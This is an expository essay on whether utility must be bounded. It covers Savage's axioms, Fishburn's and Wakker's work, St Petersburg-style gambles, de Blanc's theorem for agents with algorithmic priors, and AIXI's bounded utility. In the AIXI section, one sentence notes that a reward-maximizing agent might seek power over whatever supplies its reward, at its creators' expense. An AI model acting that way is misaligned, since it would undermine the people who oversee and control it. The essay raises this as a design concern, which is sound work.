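In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. His theory starts with a set of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is the true one. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which a certain horse wins a race. An act assigns an outcome to every state, as a bet on the horse does. Once events have probabilities, an act is a gamble in the sense used so far.

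| Axiom | What it requires | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Preferences among acts are complete and transitive. | A single ranking of all acts |
| P2 | A preference between two acts does not depend on the states in which they have the same outcome. | Preferences between acts given an event |
| P3 | The ranking of outcomes is the same given any event that matters to the chooser. | Values of outcomes that do not depend on the state |
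| P4 | Which of two events someone would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. | A ranking of events from less to more probable |
| P5 | Some outcome is better than some other. | At least one prize worth betting for |
| P6 | If one act is better than another, the states divide into finitely many events so small that changing either act to any chosen outcome on one of those events does not affect the preference. | Numerical probabilities |
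| P7 | If an act is no better than any outcome that a second act could yield given an event, it is no better than the second act given that event. The same holds with "worse" in place of "better". | Expected utility for acts with infinitely many outcomes |

Savage called P2 the sure-thing principle. Pawitan and Lee explain it with a race between horses A, B and C. One bet pays $100 if A wins, another pays $100 if B wins, and neither pays if C wins. Someone who prefers the bet on A should still prefer it if both bets also pay $100 when C wins. Savage's own example was a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before an election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he decides to buy. Pawitan and Lee point out that this example fits dominance better than P2, because the businessman compares the same two options in both cases,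 whereas P2 relates the preference between one pair of acts to the preference between another pair.

The first five axioms rank events by probability but don't assign them numbers. P6 makes numerical probabilities possible by requiring that the states can be divided into finitely many events, each as improbable as we like. If the only states are wins for A, B and C, there are too few to satisfy P6, although adding an endless series of coin tosses would help. When P6 holds alongside the other axioms, every event has exactly one numerical probability and can be divided in any proportion. P6 also plays the role of the Archimedean axiom. It rules out an outcome so terrible that even the slightest chance of it would spoil an otherwise better act, because no division of the states into finitely many events could make the chance small enough.

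Fishburn derives from P1 through P6 that expected utility ranks all acts with finitely many outcomes. This result allows utility to be unbounded, just as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does. P7 extends the ranking to all acts.

P7 is stronger than the dominance principle in the earlier proof, which compares a gamble only with single outcomes. Savage needs the stronger version because his probabilities might not be countably additive, which means that the probability of an infinite union of separate events can exceed the sum of their probabilities. Fishburn considers a random choice of a whole number in which each number has probability 0, though some number is sure to come up. Let the number n have utility n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it. The random number is certain to exceed any number named in advance, so the expected utility of the choice is 1. Yet Fishburn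 describes a ranking that values the choice at 2 and still satisfies both the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dominance over single outcomes. P7 excludes this ranking, which assigns 1.5 to a mixture that gives a three-quarters chance of the random choice and utility 0 otherwise. Every outcome of the random choice is worth less than 1.5, so P7 requires the mixture to be at least as good as the random choice, but the ranking values the random choice more.

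### Fishburn's theorem

Fishburn's Theorem 14.5 states that P1 to P7 together imply a bounded utility function. His proof begins like the earlier one, by supposing that utility has no upper limit. P6 guarantees a sequence of disjoint events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and any states left over can be added to the first event without changing its probability. Let the act f yield an outcome with utility at least 2^n on the nth event. For any given outcome, capping f's prizes at a high enough level produces an act with finitely many outcomes and an expected utility higher than the utility of that outcome. By P7, f is at least as good as the capped act, so f is better than every outcome.

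Now let g be the same as f except for a slightly better outcome on the first event. By the same reasoning, g is better than every outcome. Since f and g are each better than anything the other could yield, P7 implies that neither is better than the other, so they are equally good. But g has a better outcome on an event with probability 1/2 and the same outcome everywhere else, so P2 and P3 imply that g is better than f. This contradiction shows that utility has an upper limit, and a similar argument with very bad outcomes shows that it has a lower one.

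P7 causes the same trouble here as valuing both acts at infinity, since either way the improved prize makes no difference. This gives a defender of unbounded utility a reason to doubt the axiom. With unbounded utility, g can be better than all of its own possible outcomes. The natural thought that f must be at least as good as g if f is better than everything g could yield assumes that this can't happen. But rejecting P7 is not enough to avoid a bound, because the earlier proof needs only dominance over single outcomes. Someone who accepts that form of dominance must also reject independence, the Archimedean axiom or the gamble L.

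Fishburn published this proof sixteen years after Savage's book first came out. The book does not contain it, although Pawitan and Lee, like many others, include the bound when they state Savage's theorem. In his acknowledgments, Fishburn thanks Savage for helping him understand the theory and for playing a large part in developing the chapter on dominance axioms and bounded utility.

Arrow obtained a bound at about the same time, in work that *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (Muller and Marwala, 2019) cites alongside Menger's. Arrow used an axiom of monotone continuity in place of P6. It concerns sequences of events that shrink to nothing, such as "no heads in the first n tosses" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If one act is better than another, it must remain better when either act is changed to give some fixed outcome on the nth event, provided n is large enough.

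Applying this axiom to the acts f and g, with coin tosses as the events, leads to a bound. Since g is better than f, it must still be better if we change it to yield b after n tails, for some large n. But the changed act has only finitely many outcomes, and f is better than every such act. Unlike Fishburn's proof, this one doesn't need to treat f and g as equally good. A defender of unbounded utility could still object to the axiom. However large n is, nearly all of g's expected utility comes from outcomes after the nth toss, so replacing them with b is never a small change, even though they are very unlikely.

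### The assumption that every act is available

*Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (Cassese, 2023) traces the bound in Savage's theory to two assumptions. The first is that the states can be divided into infinitely many separate events, none of which the chooser can ignore. P6 ensures this, and in Fishburn's proof these are the events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The second is that every way of assigning outcomes to states counts as an act. Without this second assumption, an act like f, which assigns ever better outcomes to ever less probable events, might not exist.

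The second assumption is very demanding, though Savage does not list it among his seven axioms. P1 requires the chooser to rank every act, including acts that nobody could perform, some of which are hard even to imagine. If one outcome is a dry walk home without an umbrella, some act must lead to it in every state, even when it pours all evening. Cassese considers it implausible that anyone has complete preferences over so many acts when there are infinitely many states. He notes that the same assumption bounds utility in a related theory by Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, in which acts lead to gambles with known probabilities.

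The assumption simplifies the mathematics, but much of Savage's theory holds without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention a 2018 result by Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu that recovers essentially all of Savage's theorem while assuming only two different constant acts, meaning acts that each yield a single outcome whatever the state. Cassese allows a much smaller set of acts and obtains a version of expected utility in which the utilities of an act's outcomes may be unbounded.

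The essay *Utility need not be bounded* objects to the demand that expected utility should apply to every act. Some functions have no integral, and mathematicians do not conclude that those functions do not exist. Similarly, the essay argues, some acts may have no expected utility. It adds that it would be circular to choose Savage's axioms because they imply a bound and then cite them as evidence for the bound. This objection does not apply to people who find the axioms convincing in their own right. The comparison with integrals is more useful, but it leaves open what someone should do when one of her options has no expected utility. One answer is that she will never have such an option, or that a theory of choice need not cover it. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics"* (Wakker 1993) extends Savage's approach to unbounded utility, which Savage's own assumptions about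 the available acts rule out.

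## Keeping unbounded utility by limiting which gambles count

Most proofs that utility is bounded depend on St Petersburg-style gambles. Someone who wants both expected utility and unbounded utility can therefore exclude such gambles by applying the axioms only to gambles with finite expected utility. In *Unbounded expected utility and continuity* (1984), Nielsen motivates such a theory by pointing out that applied work often uses unbounded utility functions, although most earlier axiom systems required a bound.

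The restriction can be mild. Suppose a player gains utility n if the first head comes on toss n. The possible gains have no upper limit, but the expected utility is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2. A gamble whose utilities follow a bell-shaped normal distribution also has a finite expected utility, though its gains and losses can be of any size. A theory that covered only gambles with finitely many outcomes, or only those with a limit on what the player could gain or lose, would exclude both. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, covers both, along with every other gamble that has a finite expected utility.

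### Stating the restriction

The restriction is hard to state because the axioms should derive utilities from preferences, so they can't mention expected utility. Wakker illustrates the problem with a 1970 textbook by the statistician Morris DeGroot. DeGroot first derived utilities from preferences among simpler gambles and used them to select the gambles with finite expected utility. He then gave axioms for preferences among the selected gambles. Wakker objects that once utilities are available, an axiom could simply state that people prefer higher expected utility, which would make the theorem a tautology.

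Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, gives axioms for preferences over any set of gambles that contains every mixture of any two of its members. Preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when some utility function gives every gamble in the set a finite expected utility and the preferences rank the gambles by that expected utility. The axioms don't require the utility function to be bounded.

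Fishburn returned to the subject in a 1982 book. According to Wakker, one of its axioms in effect requires that extreme outcomes contribute less and less to a gamble's value the further out we look. In the linear gamble, the prizes after the tenth toss contribute about 0.012 to the expected utility, and those after the twentieth about 0.00002. In the St Petersburg gamble, the prizes after any given toss contribute an infinite amount.

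Dentcheva and Ruszczyński use a gauge, a function chosen in advance to limit how fast utility can grow. Their theory covers only gambles for which the gauge has a finite expected value. For sums of money, the gauge could be 1 plus the number of ducats won or lost. Utility could then rise in proportion to money, but not to its square.

The gauge also blocks the argument that continuity requires utility to be bounded. In that argument, a 1/n chance of a prize worth n, with nothing otherwise, converges to a certainty of getting nothing as n grows. Under the new standard, gambles converge to a limit only if the gauge's expected value also converges to its expected value at that limit. The gauge's expected value is 2 for each of these gambles and 1 for a certainty of getting nothing, so the gambles don't converge to that certainty.

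The drawback is that someone must choose the gauge before the axioms have produced a utility function. The choice is easy in a case Wakker cites from a 1974 comment by T. M. Ryan. If a person is averse to risk and can't end up with less than nothing, her utility never rises above some straight line, so every gamble with a finite expected payoff in money has a finite expected utility.

### Wakker's version of Savage's axioms

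Wakker's theorem keeps Savage's framework of states, outcomes and acts. The theory must cover all acts with finitely many outcomes, which Wakker calls step acts. It can also cover any selection of other acts with finite expected utility, provided it covers enough versions of each act with its gains or losses capped.

| Savage's axiom | Wakker's version |
|---|---|
| P1 | Preferences are complete and transitive, but only over the selected acts. |
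| P2, P3 and P6 | These apply only to step acts. |
| P4 and P5 | Unchanged |
| P7 | Conditional monotonicity: divide the states into finitely many events. If, given each event, every outcome of an act is at least as good as a certain step act, then the act is at least as good as the step act overall. The same holds with "no better" in place of "at least as good". |
| (new) | Step equivalence: every act is exactly as good as some step act. |
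| (new) | Truncation-continuity: if an act is better than a step act, it is still better after some cap on its gains. If it is worse, it is still worse after some cap on its losses. |

P7 needs rewording because it deals with one event at a time. Savage could compare two acts by replacing one with the other event by event and ranking the intermediate acts. A smaller set of acts might not include those intermediate acts, so Wakker's axiom covers all the events at once. If every act is available, the new axiom follows from P7 and Savage's other axioms.

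Savage's P7 conflicts with unbounded utility because a St Petersburg ticket is better than each of its prizes. A gamble with finite expected utility can't be better than all its prizes to the same degree. If its expected utility is 10, it has possible outcomes with utilities of at least 10, or as close to 10 as we like.

The two new axioms, step equivalence and truncation-continuity, exclude different gambles. The St Petersburg gamble is better than every step act, so it violates step equivalence. The symmetrical gamble, in which the player is equally likely to gain or lose each St Petersburg prize, could satisfy step equivalence if someone valued it at 0. It would then be better than losing 1 for certain, and truncation-continuity would require it to remain better after some cap on its gains. But any cap makes the expected gains finite and leaves the expected losses infinite, so the capped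 gamble is worse than any sure loss. The linear gamble passes the same test. For example, it is better than a sure 1.99 and remains so when its prizes are capped at 10, because the cap lowers its expected utility by only 1/512.

Wakker's axioms use preferences to define the class of acts to which those same preferences apply, which looks circular. Wakker therefore also describes a way of building the class in stages:

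1. Include all step acts.
2. Include acts whose outcomes all lie between some best and some worst outcome.
3. Include an act with limited losses but unlimited gains if some step act is better than every step act that it dominates. Treat acts with limited gains and unlimited losses in the corresponding way.
4. Include an act with unlimited gains and losses if stage 3 includes the versions of it with capped gains and with capped losses.

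The linear gamble enters at stage 3 because it dominates only step acts with expected utilities below 2, and a sure 3 is better than all of those. The St Petersburg gamble does not enter at that stage, because it dominates step acts with expected utilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no step act is better than all of them. The Pasadena game fails at stage 4 because its gains alone add up to infinity, no matter how the losses are capped.

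Savage did not foresee that his axioms imply that utility is bounded, so Wakker also checks that the new axioms don't. They hold, for instance, for a person whose utility equals the amount of money she gains or loses, with no limit in either direction.

### Mixing gambles and learning

Mixing finitely many gambles from the class of all gambles with finite expected utility always produces another gamble in the class, because the mixture's expected utility is the weighted average of theirs.

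Learning can't take a gamble out of the class either. Suppose the average size of a gamble's utility, counting losses as positive, is 10, and the chooser then learns something she had given a probability of one in 1,000. The outcomes that remain possible contributed at most 10 to the original average, and their probabilities are now 1,000 times as high, so the new average is at most 10,000. By the same reasoning, the new average is finite whenever what she learns had a probability above zero.

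Unlike a finite mixture, an infinite mixture of gambles with finite expected utility can have infinite expected utility. For each n, a sure outcome of utility 2^n has finite expected utility, but mixing these outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives the St Petersburg gamble. Wakker notes that the economist Jean-Michel Grandmont assumed in 1972 that the class contains all such infinite mixtures, and that this assumption forced utility to be bounded.

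Requiring all the gambles in the mixture to have the same modest expected utility wouldn't help. An even chance of gaining or losing 2^n has an expected utility of 0 for every n, but mixing these gambles with the same probabilities as before produces the symmetrical gamble, whose expected utility is undefined.

If someone could have any of these outcomes on request, she could make a St Petersburg gamble with just a coin. So the theory can cover all her options only if she doesn't have such an unlimited choice.

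### Readmitting the St Petersburg gamble

In *Utility need not be bounded*, Kennaway outlines more permissive axioms, which any preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms also satisfy. He starts with acts that have finitely many outcomes and adds certain limits of those acts. These limits include the linear gamble, which has finite utility, and the St Petersburg gamble, which has infinite utility. He excludes the alternating gamble, in which every other prize is a loss. He identifies the excluded gambles without referring to utility.

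This approach violates Savage's P2, much as giving the St Petersburg gamble the value ∞ violated independence. Kennaway also ranks the gamble no lower than the sweetened version, which pays 1 more whatever happens. He admits that this ranking is counterintuitive, but thinks intuition is an unreliable guide to infinite games.

This also brings back the problem with ordinary choices. If tea and poison each carry a tiny chance of a ticket, Kennaway's theory ranks them as equally good, whereas Wakker's doesn't rank them at all. Neither theory is much help in choosing between them, but Wakker's does better because it avoids a wrong ranking.

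### Whether anyone could face an excluded gamble

The exclusions would do no harm if nobody ever faced an excluded gamble. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey argued that anyone who offers the St Petersburg gamble is a liar, "pretending to have an indefinitely large bank". Goodsell reports that Jeffrey gave the same reply when the prizes were happy years of life, arguing that nobody can guarantee them on the toss of a coin.

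Kennaway points out that this reply applies equally to the linear gamble. Its prizes also have no upper limit, so no bank could guarantee them all, but its expected utility is only 2. Jeffrey's reply therefore doesn't single out the gambles that cause trouble.

Jeffrey's own theory, whose mathematics he developed with Ethan Bolker, handles the two gambles differently. Kennaway explains that nobody can construct gambles at will in this theory, because the available gambles are part of the world the chooser faces. If A and B are incompatible and one is better, an averaging axiom requires the value of "A or B" to lie strictly between their values. If A had infinite value, "A or B" would be just as good as A, so the axiom excludes infinite values. It still allows unbounded utility and the linear gamble.

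Goodsell replies to Jeffrey that the offer need not be trustworthy. If the bank pays a prize of 2^n with probability 1/n, the expected utility is still infinite, though it is only about 1.64 if the probability is 1/n². Whether the gamble belongs in the theory therefore depends on how fast the player's trust falls as the prizes grow, and Jeffrey gives no reason to think that it falls fast enough.

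Jeffrey's position is stronger than this suggests. Suppose a player thinks the chance that the bank would pay a prize of 2^n falls as 1/n². She then gives it a one-in-10,000 chance of paying 2^100, or about 10^30, which is hardly skeptical, yet the whole gamble is worth less than 2 to her. Ordinary doubts about payment are more than enough to make the expected value of the St Petersburg gamble finite.

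But her doubts don't keep the expected utility finite if the prizes grow fast enough. Suppose the bank offers 4^n instead of 2^n. Since 4^n is 2^(2n), the chance that the bank pays is 1/(2n)², and the nth term of the expected utility is 2^n/(4n²). The tenth term is about 2.6 and the twentieth about 655, so the expected utility is infinite again. Her doubts exclude every such offer only if the size of a prize multiplied by the chance that it is paid never exceeds some fixed limit. No promise could then be worth more to her than that limit, although the utility of the prizes themselves would still be unbounded.

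Doubts about banks aren't enough, either. Goodsell notes that if utility grows with the number of happy lives, Jeffrey needs the expected number of happy lives to be finite whatever we do, which is like claiming that the expected mass of gold in the universe, or the expected number of stars, is finite. That may be true, but Goodsell thinks it too optimistic to draw conclusions about physics from decision theory. He grants that a coin toss could plausibly decide the fate of unlimited numbers of people only under "outlandish theological hypotheses". But if such a hypothesis keeps some fixed positive probability however the coin lands, the expected utility is still infinite. An agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis can have the same problem.

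### Giving probability zero to what we know won't happen

The philosophers Frank Hong and Martin Smith have a different argument that no one faces the St Petersburg gamble. As Goodsell presents it, they claim that whatever a person knows has probability 1 for her, and that she always knows upper and lower limits on the utility any of her options could produce. For example, she plausibly knows before the tosses begin that the coin won't land tails 100 times in a row. The probability of a prize above 2^100 is then exactly 0, not 1 in 2^100, and the gamble is worth about 100.

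On this view, the gamble's value depends on exactly how much the player knows. If she also knew that there won't be 50 tails in a row, the gamble would be worth only about 50. Goodsell doubts that knowledge of this kind amounts to certainty. Even if she knows in advance that there won't be 100 tails in a row, she knows it better after the coin lands heads on the third toss, and she couldn't if she had been certain from the start.

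He also imagines a dart that lands at random on a board. Either the dart is certain to land on one of finitely many points, or the board contains infinitely many separate regions, each with a positive probability. In the first case, a player would have reason to risk everything on the dart hitting one of those points, just to win a chocolate bar, which seems absurd. In the second case, a gamble could pay 1/p if the dart lands in a region with probability p. If the regions have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on, as in the St Petersburg gamble.

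Hong and Smith would have to show that no one could face this gamble when the regions have those probabilities. Goodsell sees no reason why what we know about darts should match what happens after they land so neatly. One possible answer is that the player knows nobody can deliver prizes above a certain size, wherever the dart lands. But the argument then depends, like Jeffrey's, on what someone could deliver. It also needs a stronger premise, that the probability of payment drops to exactly zero at some point rather than just declining fast enough.

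### What the boundedness theorems prove

Wakker and Kennaway conclude from the theorems of Savage's and similar theories that a theory of choice should exclude some conceivable acts. Others take the theorems as evidence that utility is bounded. A commenter on Kennaway's essay compares his approach to claiming success against Arrow's theorem after excluding the elections in which its conditions conflict. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule satisfies a certain list of reasonable conditions. The commenter gives some probability to being offered the excluded gambles and has preferences about them, which Kennaway's theory would ignore.

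Kennaway replies that he excludes less than Savage does, since Savage's axioms exclude even the linear gamble when its prizes are in utility. This is true, but counting exclusions won't settle which theory is preferable, because the two exclude different kinds of things. Suppose the Pasadena game pays in ducats, and a woman values every further ducat as much as the last. Savage's theory includes the game, because any assignment of sums of money to coin tosses is an act, but it implies that nobody with her attitude to money is rational. Kennaway's theory allows her attitude but excludes the game.

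Wakker has a better argument, based on a theorem that allows unbounded utility while keeping P6 and P7, the axioms other writers mostly blamed for the bound. The theorem weakens only one of Savage's axioms, completeness, so the bound comes from combining the other axioms with the requirement to rank every act. Wakker considers completeness over so many acts the most questionable condition in decision theory, and knows of no sensible way to rank all acts when utility is unbounded.

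However, a much weaker demand than Savage's still leads to a bound. The proof for gambles with known probabilities needs only a few infinite gambles in addition to the finite ones. Someone with unbounded utility who has even one St Petersburg ticket among their options must therefore leave some options unranked or violate dominance, independence or the Archimedean axiom. If they leave the ticket unranked, they must still decide whether to take it. The theorems therefore strongly support a bound if one accepts those axioms and thinks that a rational person could rank any option they give some chance of facing. They offer little support to someone who is confident that an option like the ticket will never arise, but Jeffrey, Hong and Smith have not given good enough reasons for that confidence.

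Even if the restriction can be defended, it does not prevent recklessness. A gamble that gives a one-in-a-trillion chance of utility two trillion, and utility 0 otherwise, has only two outcomes, so even the strictest of these theories covers it. Its expected utility is 2, so the theory ranks it above a guaranteed utility of 1.

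## Agents that give some probability to every computable hypothesis

Jeffrey's reply to the St Petersburg gamble works only if the probability of a prize falls fast enough as the prize grows, and for one much-studied kind of idealized agent it doesn't. This agent gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations. A hypothesis is computable if some computer program could calculate it, given enough time and memory. The agent favors hypotheses with short programs, as Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. A hypothesis whose shortest program is L bits (zeros and ones) long gets a probability of roughly 1/2^L, so every extra bit halves the probability.

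Under this penalty, 20 extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less probable, but short programs can specify enormous numbers. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, compares two hypotheses in which one choice determines the fate of a huge number of lives. If the number is 10^100, a program of more than 332 bits is enough to offset it, because 2^332 is about 10^100. A hypothesis about someone with power over so many lives might well need that many bits. If the number is 10^(10^100), the program would need more than 10^100 bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a very short program can calculate 10^(10^100), so the second hypothesis needs hardly any more bits than the first.

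### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, turned this observation into a theorem. In his model, the environment is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent acts by choosing an input, and its utility depends on the output. It has already tried finitely many inputs and knows the results. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

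- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that matches the known results.
- Some computable function provides a positive lower limit on the probability of each of these hypotheses, given the number of its program. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
- The utility function is at least as large in size as some unbounded computable function.

Therefore, no untried input has a finite expected utility. Every unbounded computable utility function satisfies the third assumption, because it is at least as large as itself. So if an agent meets the first two assumptions and has a computable utility function, its expected utilities are all finite if and only if its utility function is bounded.

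The proof starts with a numbered list of all programs and an input k that the agent hasn't tried.

1. Let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x programs gives for input k, ignoring programs that never finish. For any computable function F, B(x) is greater than F(x) for infinitely many x. Otherwise, we could add a constant to F to make it at least as large as B everywhere. We could then write a program that finds its own number p on the list and outputs F(p) + 1. (A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist.) B(p) would have to be at least F(p) + 1, which is a contradiction.
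2. Now turn each program into a hypothesis about the environment. For inputs the agent has tried, the hypothesis gives the known results. For any other input, it runs the program on k and then searches for an output whose utility is at least as large in size as the number the program produced. If the program finishes, the search succeeds, because utility exceeds every limit in a way that a computer can check.
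3. The second assumption gives a lower limit on the probability of each of these hypotheses. Let q(x) be the largest value of 1 divided by that limit among the hypotheses made from the first x programs, rounded up. Since q is computable, B(x) is greater than q(x) for infinitely many x. In each such case, the program that produced B(x) yields a hypothesis with probability at least 1/q(x) and a utility at least as large in size as B(x). The product is more than 1.

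The expected utility is therefore a sum with infinitely many terms of absolute value greater than 1, so it does not converge. The agent's own uncertainty already amounts to a St Petersburg gamble, even if nobody offers it one.

One attempted counterexample used a hand-picked list of hypotheses whose probabilities fell fast enough for the sum to converge. It failed because, under the theorem, the agent must give positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits the data. For each of these, there are others that agree with it on all the inputs tried so far and differ elsewhere, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold every day except next Tuesday. De Blanc's own hypotheses are of this kind, so observations can't refute them until the agent tries something new.

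The second assumption is easier to give up. Suppose all the hypotheses that fit the data are listed in order, and let u_n be the largest absolute utility that the nth one assigns to any of the first n inputs. If the nth hypothesis gets a probability proportional to 1/2^n divided by the larger of u_n and 1, then for any given input, the terms of the expected utility shrink at least as fast as 1/2^n from some point on, so the sum converges. The agent still gives every computable hypothesis some probability, and its utility can be unbounded.

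This escape has two drawbacks. The probabilities have no computable lower limit, because the utility a program implies, unlike its length, can't be found without running it, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. The probabilities also make a hypothesis less probable merely because more is at stake if it is true. De Blanc's theorem is a strong objection to unbounded utility for anyone who thinks a hypothesis's probability should depend on its simplicity and the evidence, not on how good or bad it would be if true.

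### Repeated choices

In the 2007 model, the agent could avoid the problem by repeating an action whose result it knows. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, rules this out with a model in which the agent acts repeatedly and receives a perception after each action. The agent's utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. It compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action after any history, rather than single actions.

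Utility must now be unbounded above in the sense that, for every number m, some finite sequence of perceptions guarantees a utility above m, whatever the agent perceives later. A program must also be able to recognize such guarantees. Under these conditions, every policy has an expected utility that is infinite or undefined, no matter how much the agent has already observed. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility is always undefined.

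Cancelling out the environments in which two policies do equally well, as the tea drinker wanted to cancel the chance of a St Petersburg ticket, is not enough to compare the policies. It might remove the environments that de Blanc uses for his proof, because the agent's perceptions in them don't depend on what it does. But a small change to their programs produces environments that deliver the enormous utility only if the agent's next action is A, and others that require B. The difference in expected utility between A and B then has infinitely many large terms in favor of each, and their sum is undefined.

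De Blanc thinks his most questionable assumption is that the agent cares only about its own perceptions. He compares this to caring about one's perceptions of family and friends rather than about the people themselves. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares about the world itself, though he thinks the argument might extend to some such agents. Yudkowsky's example suggests that it does, because the lives in it count toward the agent's utility even if the agent never sees them.

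De Blanc also suggests using fewer hypotheses or an uncomputable utility function. In his example of the latter, utility is the length of the shortest program that could generate the agent's perceptions. This utility function is unbounded, but its expected value is finite under his illustrative prior, which gives the ith program a probability proportional to 1/2^i, because that program has only about log₂ i bits. But under the more usual weights of 1/2^L for a program of L bits, the average program length is infinite, and so is the expected utility. Under either prior, the agent would value random noise above everything else, since noise has no short description. De Blanc's simplest suggestion is a bounded utility function.

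### How AIXI keeps its utility bounded

The best-known agent with a prior of this kind is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no one could run as a program. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI chooses actions to maximize its expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted exponentially more. If rewards go on forever, AIXI's definition must also specify how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

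*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the standard version of AIXI, in which the reward at each step comes from a finite set and is multiplied by a discount factor. The discount factors for all future steps add up to a finite number, so AIXI's utility is bounded and de Blanc's theorem does not apply to it. For example, if the largest reward is 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 1 with factors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, or 99 with factors of 0.99, 0.99², 0.99³ and so on.

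Rewards must be both limited and discounted. Without a limit, a short program could specify an enormous reward at the first step. Without discounting, it could specify a reward of 1 at every step for an enormous number of steps.

Another way to limit total reward is to ignore all rewards after a certain step, called the horizon. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, was unsure whether the choice of horizon would matter much, as long as it was large and simple to describe. He gave 2^(2^16), or 2^65,536, as an example. If rewards never exceed 1, this horizon makes utility bounded, but the bound is so high that very improbable hypotheses can still determine what the agent does. A hypothesis that predicts the maximum total reward could outweigh a guaranteed reward of 1 if its program is shorter than 65,536 bits, about a few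 pages of text.

Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's rewards with a more general utility function on whole histories of actions and perceptions, partly because an agent built to maximize reward might seek power over whatever supplies the reward, even at its creators' expense. They require the utility function to be continuous: along any history, the utilities of all histories that share its first n steps must get arbitrarily close together as n grows. The number of times a green light flashes, for example, is not a continuous utility function, because however long the light has stayed dark, it could still flash any number of times.

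Continuity implies that utility is bounded here, because the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step. Suppose utility had no upper limit. Then it would have no upper limit among the histories that begin with some particular first step, or among those that continue with some particular second step, and so on. Following these steps forever produces a history with finite utility, even though at every step it could still have continued to a history with utility as high as we like. Continuity rules this out. The new utility functions are therefore much more varied than discounted rewards, but still bounded.

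Wyeth and Hutter also show that bounding the utility function doesn't by itself guarantee that a best policy exists. In their example, the agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and nothing if it never does. Waiting until step 2 earns 1/2, and waiting until step 100 earns 0.99. No utility exceeds 1, but whatever step the agent plans to press the button at, it would do better to wait one more. If the utility function is continuous, a best policy always exists.

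Wyeth and Hutter also suggest a new way to treat programs that stop predicting after finitely many steps, which is to read them as a sign of ignorance about what comes next, though they might instead represent the agent's death. One way for an agent to handle this ignorance is to assume the worst possible continuation. Doing so wouldn't rescue unbounded utility, because the environments in de Blanc's proof never stop producing perceptions.

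### Penalizing large influence

Someone who wants to keep utility unbounded could change the prior instead. The best-developed proposal is the economist Robin Hanson's response to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger promises to save a vast number of lives in exchange for a few dollars. If N people exist, only a few of them can each be solely responsible for what happens to all the others, so a person picked at random has at most about a 1/N chance of being in that position. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. Unlike the prior that divides by utility, it has a rationale other than making the sum converge.

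If the penalty makes the chance of being able to save N lives 1/N, the expected number saved is 1, however large N is. But this isn't enough to make the total over all values of N finite.

| Probability of being able to save N lives, up to a constant factor | Contribution to expected lives saved | Total over all N |
|---|---|---|
| 1/N | 1 | Infinite |
| 1/N² | 1/N | Infinite |
| 1/2^L × 1/N, where L is the length of the shortest program for N | 1/2^L | Finite |

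The probabilities in the first row can't belong to mutually exclusive hypotheses, because they add up to infinity. Those in the second row fall faster than the leverage penalty requires, yet the expected number of lives is still infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for program length, as in the last row. Someone would have to run a program to find out how many lives are at stake, so the combined prior has no computable lower limit and doesn't contradict de Blanc's theorem.

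One objection is that the agent could never believe it had much influence. Yudkowsky replies that this depends on the size of N. If the roughly 10^11 humans who have ever lived are responsible for 10^80 centuries of future life, the prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10^−68. Overcoming that prior takes only 226 bits of evidence, and he estimates that the eyes deliver about a million bits per second.

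For N = 10^(10^100), no human could ever collect enough evidence. Even if the stranger tore open the sky to prove his powers, the agent would still be sure he was lying about the lives. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a physicist finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy, but they imply that our descendants could number 10^(10^100). The agent must reject the equations, however strongly experiments support them.

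The agent might still behave sensibly toward the stranger. Suppose the sky is a billion times more likely to tear open if he is honest than if he is lying. Seeing it happen then raises the probability of his claim from 1/N to about a billion divided by N. The expected number of lives saved is now about a billion, so the agent should pay, even though it remains virtually certain that he is lying. This defense works only for choices in which the N lives are at stake. If the stranger adds that a certain horse will win tomorrow's race if his story is true, the agent would ignore the tip when betting, although most people who had just watched him open the sky would take it seriously.

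Yudkowsky is uneasy about this too. He says that after seeing such evidence, he would conclude that his original probability was a mistake. He defends this inconsistency by arguing that humans have limited computing power, but an idealized agent that has already considered every computable hypothesis can't use that defense.

Hanson's rationale also applies only when the stakes are other people, or at least things that could have been in the agent's position. If the stranger offers one person a moment of pleasure N times as intense as usual, the offer does not involve N people among whom the agent's position would be rare. Someone whose utility increases without bound with the intensity of pleasure therefore needs a different reason to think the offer improbable.

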